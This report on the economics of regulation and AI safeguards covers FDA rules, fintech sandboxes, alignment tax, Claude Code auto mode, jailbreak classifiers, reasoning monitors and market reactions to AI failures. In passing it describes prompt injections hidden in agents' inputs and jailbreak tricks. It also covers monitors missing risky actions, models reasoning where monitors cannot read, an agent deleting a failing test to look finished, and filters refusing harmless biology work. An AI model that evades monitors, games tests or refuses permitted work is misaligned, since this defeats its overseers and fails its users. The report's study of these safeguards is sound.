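Clear rules can still be too burdensome. In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2023) studied what happened when the FDA loosened its rules for some established types of medical device but not others. Innovation increased in the deregulated types, especially among small firms and those with little regulatory experience. More firms entered the market, and procedures that used the devices became cheaper. A summary published by the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favors less regulation, adds that deregulation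 can make products safer. Rogers suggests this may be because the change exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. If so, manufacturers became more careful when they were liable for more of the harm, as the accident model predicts.

By contrast, *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* finds that without information from regulatory testing, risk would shut down the market for new devices altogether. It uses differences between European and American rules to estimate how much testing is best. By its measure, American requirements were close to the best level, while Europe could have increased the total benefit by 20 percent by requiring more tests before sale.

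These results are compatible. A required test gives doctors a reason to buy a new device when they can't tell whether it is safe. Once that type of device has been in use for years, doctors know much more about it, and another round of approval adds cost but little information. Frontier models seem closer to the first case, since each new generation can do things that nobody has had time to observe, while a retailer's fifth AI refund agent is closer to the second.

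### Regulatory sandboxes

In 2016 Britain's financial regulator opened a "sandbox", in which selected firms could test new products on real customers for a limited time under its supervision. More than fifty countries have since copied the idea.

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found that firms raised 15 percent more capital after entering a regulatory sandbox. Their chance of raising any capital rose by 50 percent, for example from 10 percent to about 15 percent. They were also more likely to survive and obtained more patents.

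The regulator chose the firms and presumably tried to choose good ones. But it admitted them in groups at different times, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that hadn't yet. This removes much of the selection effect, since the regulator chose the later firms too. Some of the effect would remain if firms tended to apply just when their prospects were improving.

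An earlier version of the paper, *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, suggests that the gain came from investors learning more about the firms, and from the firms facing lower regulatory costs or less uncertainty about the rules. The first effect comes from oversight itself, because a regulator's close attention reassures people who can't inspect the product. The second comes from help with the rules, and perhaps some relief from them. The funding figures combine both effects, so they don't measure the return on stricter supervision.

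Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also found benefits for firms outside the sandbox, so the supervised firms did not keep the whole advantage.

### Tests of Porter's hypothesis

Researchers have tested Porter's claims about regulation and innovation more than any other idea in this field. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20*, a review of two decades of research, finds fairly good support for the weak form, that regulation leads firms to innovate. Companies that face stricter environmental rules tend to spend more on research and to patent more pollution-control technology. This is unsurprising because a firm that has to cut its emissions will look for a cheaper way to do it. Some of that spending may replace research that would have been more profitable.

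Evidence is much more mixed for the strong form, which holds that the innovation more than repays the cost. *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (Cohen and Tubb, 2018) combined 103 publications. The most common result was no statistically significant effect. Positive effects were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of individual firms or industries. The OECD also describes the evidence as inconclusive.

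The OECD's account of how regulation changes a market helps explain the gap between countries and firms. Some firms close because they can't cope with a new rule, and production moves to more efficient ones. Suppose a country has two factories with 100 workers each. One makes 10 units per worker and the other makes 20, for an average of 15. A new rule cuts output per worker by 5 percent at both, to 9.5 and 19. The weaker factory closes and its workers move to the stronger one. The country's average rises 27 percent to 19, although the rule made both factories less productive. An economist could count the national gain as a success for regulation, even if neither owner would consider the rule a competitive advantage.

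Industries also differ in how much room they have to improve. The review describes American power companies in the 1970s whose productivity growth slowed sharply under limits on sulphur dioxide. It also describes oil refineries around Los Angeles that became more productive than other refineries despite stricter air-quality rules. A power station that must buy cleaner coal just pays more for fuel, while a refinery that redesigns its process may find other savings.

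The results also depend on when they are measured. In a study of manufacturers in Quebec, productivity fell at first and then recovered over the next few years, most clearly in industries that faced foreign competition. Firms pay for compliance immediately but need time to develop and install something better, so a study of only the first year will find mostly costs. More recent studies tend to allow for this delay and have found more support for Porter's hypothesis. AI adopters might recover their costs faster than a refinery because they can change their software in weeks, but a model can become obsolete before a safeguard designed for it has paid for itself.

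### Better comparisons, smaller gains

Across this evidence, the apparent benefit to business tends to shrink as the comparison gets better. Databricks compared very different companies and reported a twelvefold gap. Levine and Toffel matched companies on their past performance and still found a difference in survival that is too large to believe. Researchers found no significant effect on business when a lottery chose which workplaces OSHA inspected. These studies measure different kinds of oversight, so the trend doesn't prove that the larger figures are wrong, but selection effects would produce this pattern.

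The evidence for safety benefits is stronger. Injuries fell after random inspections in California and probably in the federal programme too, with no detectable damage to sales or jobs. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that enforcement works more consistently than other measures, though its effects are smaller. This is a good argument for oversight, but it differs from the consultancies' claim that oversight is a competitive advantage.

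Several findings don't fit this pattern. Lo and colleagues report that safety certification raised profits, and the gains were larger at manufacturers with complex, tightly linked operations, where one fault can quickly spread. If selection doesn't explain this result, it could apply to companies that connect many AI agents. The sandbox firms also did well under supervision, although supervision came with other help. By contrast, Rogers found that established medical devices did better with less regulation, and in Watson's study, plants with high fines were more likely to close. The expensive improvements at those plants mainly protected workers, but the owners had to pay for them.

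## Measured costs and savings of safeguards in AI systems

The costs of AI safeguards are comparatively easy to measure because engineers can test the same model with and without them. These costs depend heavily on whom the safeguard protects. Some safeguards keep a model from damaging its user's work, which gives customers a better product. Others keep users from harming strangers, and most customers notice these only when the model refuses a harmless request. Nearly all the measurements concern frontier developers' products, and several come from the company that sells the safeguard, but adopters use many of the same tools.

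### What safety training does to a model's abilities

Developers usually make a model safer by training it further, which can weaken abilities it already had. This loss is the part of the alignment tax that researchers measure most often. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If a model scores J₀ on reasoning tests before safety training and J₁ afterwards, the tax is J₀ − J₁, or zero if the score did not fall. For example, a model that drops from 80 percent to 76 percent has an alignment tax of 4 percentage points.

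In the best-known early case, the training was worth more than it cost. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its GPT-3 models on people's judgments of which answers were better. Human raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2 percent of the computing that GPT-3 had needed. That figure excludes the pay of the people who supplied the judgments. Scores fell on several tests of reading comprehension and translation, but OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the new training.

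Customers got a better product mainly because the training taught the model to do what they asked. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it might answer a question with more questions. The InstructGPT result is therefore weak evidence about the cost of teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests.

More recent work on reasoning models finds that safety training does reduce their abilities. In *Safety Tax* (2025), training models to reason made them better at hard problems but less safe, and later safety training made them safe again but worse at reasoning. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adds that when the *Safety Tax* researchers compared two sets of safety examples, the set that made the model safer also reduced its general ability more.

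Researchers have several ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes methods that freeze the parameters most important for reasoning, or that use examples meant to activate the model's existing knowledge of safety. *SAVeR²* selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for results that software can check. Another method averages the model's parameters from before and after safety training. The 2025 survey concludes that such methods reduce the loss but still leave a slight one.

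A slight loss in performance may not matter to a customer. A retailer that uses a model to handle refunds loses nothing if the model gets a little worse at competition mathematics, but would care if it started refusing to deal with angry shoppers. But a developer competing for first place in a public ranking may care about a two-point drop that no customer would notice.

### Sandboxes and automatic approval

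Coding agents are the clearest case of oversight that speeds up work. Agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. One wrong command can delete a database, so Claude Code used to ask for permission before most changes and commands, and the programmer had to stay at the desk to answer.

A sandbox removes the need for most permission requests by limiting the damage a mistake can do. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a sandbox in which the agent can change files only in the project's folder and connect only to approved servers. Both limits are necessary. Without the network limit, an agent hijacked by a malicious web page could send out the programmer's passwords, and without the file limit, it could break out of the sandbox and reach the network anyway. Within these limits, the agent works without asking permission. Anthropic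 found that sandboxing reduced permission requests by 84 percent in its own use.

Somebody has to adjust the sandbox whenever the agent needs a new tool, and the agent can't update a live website from inside it. For such work, Anthropic built "auto mode", in which a second AI model approves commands in the programmer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the steps:

1. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. So do edits in the project folder, which the programmer can review later.
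2. For everything else, the second model gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the command again and reasons it through before deciding.

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick check alone blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced this to 0.4 percent. After a wrongful block, the agent usually just tries another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent stops and requests human input.

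The slower check also lets through a larger share of dangerous actions. In 52 real cases where Claude had gone beyond its instructions, the full system missed 17 percent, compared with 6.6 percent for the quick check alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 percent of the risky actions in 128 ambiguous scenarios. Many got through as edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't check. Miss rates depend heavily on the cases chosen, and ambiguous cases are harder than everyday work, so a typical user shouldn't expect a miss rate of 81 percent.

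The value of an automatic reviewer also depends on the model it reviews. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, in which testers hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. Automatic review cut the success rate of these attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19 percent to 6 percent. Against three recent Claude models, 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded with all permission checks off and none succeeded in auto mode, so the models' own training, rather than the reviewer, prevented nearly all of them.

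### How much speed automatic approval buys

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Whether that makes a company faster depends on how its programmers worked before. Automatic approval saves a lot of time for programmers who used to answer every permission request, but it adds a little extra computing and a few wrongful blocks for those who ran without checks. In mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and for those programmers auto mode adds safety but not speed.

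Auto mode can make the biggest difference at a company that won't let its staff switch the checks off. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, considered switching them off too dangerous. With auto mode, one of its engineers started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and had three sets of edits ready for review in the morning. This is the mechanism Craig Wiley of Databricks proposed, in which people allow a project because of its controls when they would otherwise forbid it. Anthropic chose to write about Nuro, which is its customer, but the story is more informative than most because it is clear what the company would have done without the safeguard.

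Anthropic also reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 percent more sets of edits. This could be a selection effect, since programmers who give agents long tasks submit more edits and have more reason to turn auto mode on. More edits don't necessarily mean more finished software either, as the records of automated software tests showed.

The gain probably won't give any company a lasting lead. Anthropic has published its sandbox software for anyone to use, and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, already has automatic review. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most subscribers for the computing that auto mode's checks use, which suggests it considers the safeguard worth covering the cost of.

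### Reviewers who approve without reading

Auto mode only has to be better than the human review it replaces, which is often poor. Users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic ran an experiment to test whether they are.

In one coding study, 1,053 professional testers worked without knowing what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers rejected about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after they had answered 50 or more requests.

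These results allow a rough comparison of human approval with auto mode. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A programmer who spends ten seconds on each request would need almost three hours to review them all and, at the testers' rate, would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. Auto mode would stop about nine and, at the error rate in Anthropic's earlier test, wrongly block about four harmless requests.

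The experiment probably understates how well human reviewers perform, because the testers had no stake in the code. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve commands by hand may be working on riskier systems.

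People do pay attention to questions that seem worth it. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude proposes before it starts a job. Some also go back to checking every step when a mistake would be serious. An engineer at the software company Gusto does this when an agent works on the company's live systems, and Anthropic recommends it for high-stakes changes.

An adopter can therefore get more from its reviewers by asking them fewer, bigger questions. The retailer could also easily repeat Anthropic's experiment by occasionally adding an obviously wrong refund to the queue, to check whether the employee who approves refunds over $50 is reading them.

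### Filters against misuse

Unlike a sandbox, which protects the customer who pays for it, a filter against misuse mostly protects other people from the customer. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with things like chemical weapons. Some users get around this with a "jailbreak", a prompt that tricks the model into answering.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's defense, which uses two smaller AI models called classifiers. One reads each request, and the other scores the answer as the main model writes it and cuts it off if it looks harmful. The classifiers learn from artificial examples based on a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. The list permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for instance, but forbids explaining how to purify restricted ones.

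In an estimated 4,720 hours of attacks on a prototype safeguard, nobody found a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype was almost unusable because it refused about 44 percent of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. The next version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, which Anthropic notes was not a statistically significant increase. It needed 23.7 percent more computing than the unguarded model.

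In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced both costs. They first replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. If a user tells the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", the answer alone would look like a recipe, but the classifier can also see the instruction to disguise them. This change increased the filter's computation by about half, so they added a simpler first check called a probe. The probe uses the large sets of internal numbers that the main model produces as it works. It multiplies them by weights, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. This takes very little computation because the main model has already calculated the numbers. Only suspicious exchanges go on to the check that needs more computation.

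| | First generation | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Wrongful refusals | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filter | 0.05% of harmless queries |
| Results of attacks | Blocked 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the unguarded model | One serious weakness in 198,000 attempts by human testers |

Cunningham and colleagues report a fortyfold saving relative to their own costlier intermediate version. Compared with the first generation, the saving is roughly 25-fold. The improvement in protection is less certain. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against a first-generation system and one in 198,000 attempts against the successor. At the earlier rate, they would have found about four in the successor, so the lower count could be partly luck.

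The lower cost makes a developer much more likely to use the filter voluntarily. Suppose a filter costs $24 million a year and prevents $100 million of expected harm, nearly all of it to strangers. A profit-seeking developer will pay for it only if it would bear at least 24 percent of that harm. If the price falls to $1 million, 1 percent is enough. Research that makes safeguards cheaper can therefore narrow the gap between private and social returns without a change in the law.

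### Who pays for wrongful refusals

Refusal rates differ widely between customers, which an average doesn't show. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the filters to flag almost all biology questions and many cybersecurity questions. In Anthropic's own apps, a weaker model answered the flagged requests, but programmers who connected to Fable 5 directly got a refusal unless they had enabled this fallback.

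*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports how counting every refusal as a failure changed Fable 5's scores in outside tests. Its score on an overall index compiled by the testing company Vals AI fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score fell from 93 to 56 percent and its rank from second to 94th. The filters behind these refusals could have made the model useless for a biologist's work, though they would hardly have affected an accountant's.

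Anthropic says in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that using a crude filter let it release the model weeks or months earlier than waiting for a precise one. A safeguard that mainly protects third parties can therefore speed up a launch, but only if the developer would otherwise have waited, and a rival willing to launch with no filter would have been faster still. An update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, though Anthropic said Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic still screens every request to its Fable models, including Fable 5.2.

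The safeguards also required skilled staff. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in the month before launch, the company moved people from other teams to double the number working on its cybersecurity safeguards. After researchers at Amazon found a way past the cybersecurity filter, Anthropic trained a new one that blocked their technique over 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Several less capable models that Anthropic tested could find the same software flaws, so some refusals may protect almost nobody.

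### The price of readable reasoning

Developers also oversee reasoning models by monitoring the steps they write out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, explains in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the monitor is typically another AI model, which checks both actions and reasoning. If an agent writes that it will delete a failing test to make its code look finished, the monitor can stop it before it does. This works only if the model reasons in words and those words match what it does.

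Keeping a model's reasoning readable slows the model down, because it has to write the reasoning out one small piece of text, or token, at a time. *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026) compared two versions of a recommendation system. One wrote out its reasoning and produced an average of 2,840 tokens per case. The other reasoned mostly in internal numbers that people can't read and produced 122. Their recommendations were of similar quality, but the first version took 1,020 seconds to process 1,000 cases, about 3.5 times as long as the second, which took 295.

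The saving from hidden reasoning was smaller in mathematics. In *LaTER* (2026), a model explores a problem in hidden form and then writes out a shorter argument. On problems from AIME 2025, an American mathematics competition, this reduced token use by 32 percent, and the score rose from 70.0 to 73.3 percent, or one more question in thirty. The method keeps some written reasoning because removing it can hurt performance on problems that need exact, step-by-step checking. Customers therefore benefit from some readable reasoning, but a developer that keeps all of it for oversight gives up a saving that will grow if hidden reasoning improves.

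Even developers that keep written reasoning may find it less useful for oversight. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better basic training helps models solve problems without writing anything down, and that some later training can increase their control over what they write. OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from AISI's tests that many properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

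Developers may be able to recover some lost monitorability, but this requires another stage of training. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models to make their written reasoning more informative about their final output. In three models with degraded reasoning, this restored most or all of the monitor's lost performance.

A developer that pays to keep its models' reasoning readable may have trouble getting credit for it. Anthropic, for example, blocks requests that try to extract the reasoning of its Fable models, so customers can't easily check how readable it is. The developer would have the same problem as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's market, where buyers can't tell which cars are good.

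The safeguards that save customers time may be less affected if agents' reasoning becomes unreadable. Auto mode's command checks would still work because they use only the user's messages and the agent's commands. But they can't catch an agent that plans something harmful through steps that each look harmless.

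## Whether the market rewards safer AI developers

A developer can measure what a safeguard costs by running its model with and without it, but it can't measure the safeguard's revenue this way because customers pay one price for the whole model. Researchers have tried to measure the value of safety through consumer experiments and share prices. How particular developers have fared also offers some evidence.

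### What users would pay

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (Carroll, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports a choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. In such experiments, people choose between products that differ in several ways, and researchers infer how much each difference matters to them. This one covered 11 ethical principles for AI systems used in medicine, finance and education. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, while sustainability and solidarity, which mainly benefit other people, mattered relatively little. The largest group, 47 percent of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

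*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) asked people to bid for a label that would reveal which AI shopping systems had poor data security. They could bid up to 30 units of the experiment's money, and they tended to bid more than 15, the amount that would have served them best. People will evidently pay more for data security than it is worth to them when they benefit personally and the label is perfectly reliable. Buyers of real AI models can seldom be sure of either condition.

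Larger claims have weaker evidence. IADS's *How responsible AI protects the bottom line* (2025), a summary of a *Harvard Business Review* article, reports that features such as privacy and auditability raised adoption by up to 63 percent among 3,268 consumers. If 20 in 100 people would adopt a product without these features, a 63 percent increase would mean about 33 would adopt it with them. But 63 percent was the best result, and people often spend less freely in shops than in studies.

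Labels alone may have little effect. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024), calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people thought it would act in their interest. The estimate was an 11 percent increase in the odds of a more favorable answer, but the plausible range ran from a 20 percent decrease to a 55 percent increase, so the study could have missed a useful effect. In another experiment, a certification label raised people's intention to use an AI system and reduced their trust in systems without one. If that result holds up, the first developers to earn a credible certificate could take customers from the rest.

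Trust seems to have more effect on whether people will pay for AI than on how much they will pay. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that a one-unit increase in trust in AI multiplied the odds that someone would pay a monthly fee for an AI service by 1.52, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 60 percent. Among people willing to pay something, trust had no significant link with the amount. Median amounts were small, at $8.99 a month for help at work and $2 for mental health support. In Klein and Leffler's theory, a higher price keeps a seller honest, but a software company can also profit from trust by signing up more users at the same price. However, the study measured trust in AI generally, not trust in one developer over another.

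Users could also reward sycophancy, a model's habit of telling people what they want to hear, which feels pleasant but can lead to bad decisions. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found strong evidence that users don't want more of it than current models already provide. That's reassuring, but it doesn't mean they want less. The results are consistent with developers having already adjusted their models to the amount users like.

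The most important gap in the evidence is what companies would pay for a frontier model that is safer for third parties, which is the kind of safety the market is most likely to neglect. No one appears to have published a choice experiment that measures this.

### Share prices after AI failures

An event study compares the change in a company's share price after some news with the change expected from how the rest of the market moved. If a share falls 3 percent on a day when it was expected to rise 1 percent, its abnormal return is −4 percent.

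*Are companies better off with AI?* (Song, Deng and Wang, 2024) examined 120 failures of AI services at listed companies. Share prices fell after the failures, especially at small companies and in more recent years. Accuracy failures hurt prices most, followed by failures of safety, then privacy, then fairness. That order makes sense if investors care mainly about faults that drive customers away, since a customer notices a wrong answer much sooner than an unfair pattern across thousands of decisions.

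A much smaller study, *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024), found a much larger loss, with an average abnormal return of −21.04 percent at five American financial firms. With so few firms, one large loss can dominate the average. If one firm had lost 80 percent, the other four would have lost an average of only about 6 percent. Listed companies lose about 0.9 percent on average after a cyber incident, so 21 percent is a poor guide to the loss from a typical AI failure.

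Event studies of AI also have a problem with the comparison group. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) points out that bad news for one company can raise a rival's share price. Suppose a chipmaker's shares fall 5 percent and its competitors' shares rise 1 percent because investors expect them to win its customers. Measured against those competitors, the chipmaker appears to have lost 6 percent.

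In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) studied what happened to American shares when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which made investors think harder about both the profits and the dangers of AI. They excluded technology firms, so their results concern companies that adopt AI. They measured how well each firm managed social risks by its existing ESG rating, a score for environmental, social and governance practices.

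Over the next two weeks, the fifth of firms with the worst ratings had abnormal returns of −2.9 percent, while the best fifth gained about 1 percent. Nearly all the difference was between the worst firms and everyone else, so investors seemed to penalize bad management rather than reward excellent management. The gap was wider among firms more exposed to AI, and ratings for privacy and data security were most strongly linked to returns.

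Analysts did not change their profit forecasts differently for the two groups, so Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors wanted a higher return for holding the riskier shares. The increase needn't be large. If investors require 8 percent a year, a firm that will earn $10 million every year is worth $125 million. If they require 8.33 percent, it is worth $120 million, or 4 percent less. A badly rated firm would then pay about a third of a percentage point more for its capital, a real but modest incentive.

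On the day ChatGPT was released, the chair of the Federal Reserve also signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the whole market jumped. Ceccarelli and Wang controlled for industry and other characteristics, and they found a similar gap when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman a year later, which makes coincidence less likely. The later returns are harder to interpret. From 2023 to 2024, an investor who bought the badly rated, AI-exposed firms and bet against the well-rated ones would have made around 55 percent. Ceccarelli and Wang see this as compensation for bearing risk, but it could also mean that investors had overreacted, or that careless firms did well out of AI.

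None of this evidence measures how investors treat frontier developers, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private throughout the period and had no daily share price to study. Even for companies that adopt AI, Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* finds that investors lack the data on AI incidents needed to quantify the risk.

### Anthropic's growth among businesses

Anthropic is the obvious case for anyone who thinks safety sells. The most widely quoted figures on its market share come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. In December 2025, Menlo estimated how American companies divided their spending on language models:

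| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Menlo has an interest in making Anthropic look successful, and it based its estimates on a survey of about 500 decision-makers rather than on the developers' accounts. But Anthropic's revenue grew very fast over the same period, so the direction of Menlo's estimates is almost certainly right.

The rival explanation, which Kahn reported, is that Claude was better at coding. Menlo put Anthropic's share of the coding market at 54 percent and OpenAI's at 21 percent. If coding made up half of all spending, Anthropic would have had only 26 percent of the other half, behind OpenAI's 33 percent. Coding's true share may differ, but a lead in coding alone could account for Anthropic's whole lead. Menlo named performance as the main reason companies switch between models.

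Safety may have helped in ways these figures don't show. A bank might consider only developers it trusts and then choose the best of their models, in which case trust and quality would both be necessary. To separate their effects, we would need an event that changed Anthropic's reputation without changing Claude, and something close to that happened in February 2026.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

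The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still barred its customers from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

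Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's opinion to reconstruct the dispute. In January 2026 Hegseth, the war secretary, ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The president then announced that every federal agency would stop doing business with the company, and Hegseth announced that military contractors would have to cut their commercial ties with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, a label meant for products that an adversary might sabotage. Three days later his department ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

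Anthropic sued in two courts because, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its appeal brief, the department had made separate designations under two laws. The courts disagreed:

| 2026 | Court | Designation under defense contracting law | Designation under the 2018 supply-chain security law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | Blocked for the time being | |
| 8 April | Appeals court, Washington | | Left in force during the case |
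| August | District court, San Francisco | Ruled unlawful | |
| 25 September | Appeals court, Washington | | Upheld, 2–1 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company a fair process. *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (ABC News, 2026) quotes her conclusion that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". The appeals court in Washington accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

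Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The government made this argument in September, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

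The dispute brought Anthropic new users almost immediately. At the end of February, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, just after OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Claude had not changed that week, so the publicity is the likely cause. But some of the new users may have been protesting against the government or OpenAI rather than choosing a safer product. Anthropic had also advertised at the Super Bowl three weeks earlier. The company weakened a central promise in its safety policy the same week as the dispute, which evidently deterred few people. Download rankings also don't measure how many people kept using Claude or paid for it.

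The losses are no easier to measure. The Pentagon contract was worth less than the damage Anthropic feared elsewhere. Its chief commercial officer said in a court filing that a partner had switched to a rival model, costing Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue, and that talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions had been disrupted. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the planned government-wide ban could have cost the company billions. Anthropic needed to show serious harm to win its case, so these figures are probably high. The appeals judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

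*Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the government conceded in court that the designation under defense contracting law did not stop contractors from using Claude for other work.

In early April, a month after the designation, Anthropic announced that its revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $30 billion, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025. The entire Pentagon contract was worth less than 1 percent of that. Most of the growth surely came from demand for Claude as a coding tool, and nobody knows what revenue would have been without the dispute. The dispute did not ruin the company, but a lasting ban on all commercial ties might have come much closer to doing so.

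Anthropic's two limits protected people whom the military might watch or attack, and the government, the customer expected to pay for Claude, wanted those limits removed. The theory predicts this when a safeguard protects outsiders. Unlike most customers, though, the government could punish a supplier as well as stop buying from it. It remained interested in Claude after the dispute, and by August it was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with powerful cyber capabilities.

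### What public failures cost xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI has marketed the looser restrictions on its chatbot Grok. The Decision Lab's *Ethical AI as a Market Differentiator* describes Grok's unfiltered chat features as an apparent attempt to stand out from competitors. It predicts that companies this irresponsible will eventually lose customers and talent and have to pay damages in court.

xAI kept winning investment and contracts soon after its worst failures. In July 2025, its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each for xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Around the following New Year, users got Grok to produce sexualized images of real women and of children. Regulators in several countries opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the service. On 6 January 2026, in the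 middle of the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, exceeding its $15 billion target. Within a week, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the Pentagon would add Grok to its networks. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI at a valuation of $250 billion.

Investors presumably agreed to most of that funding before the scandal broke, and they were investing in Musk and xAI's enormous data centers as well as Grok. They might have paid more for a company with a cleaner record. WIRED reported that xAI lost a place in a government-wide purchasing programme in August 2025 because of the Hitler posts, though it won one the next month. xAI was also not in the top three in Menlo's figures for business spending, perhaps because companies distrusted it, its product was weaker or it started late.

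xAI's record shows that a developer can have safety failures and still raise money and sell to the government, though it doesn't show that such failures are harmless to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes intimate images made without consent as a market failure because the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to victims. The image scandal fits that description, since the women in Grok's pictures were not necessarily its customers and may have had no subscription to cancel.

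### Why American companies choose Chinese models

Companies that build products on AI models can choose from many suppliers, and their choices suggest how much they value a developer's safety work. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to The Record's summary, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, start-ups and large companies were adopting the models because they are cheap, easy to customize and work well. Examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

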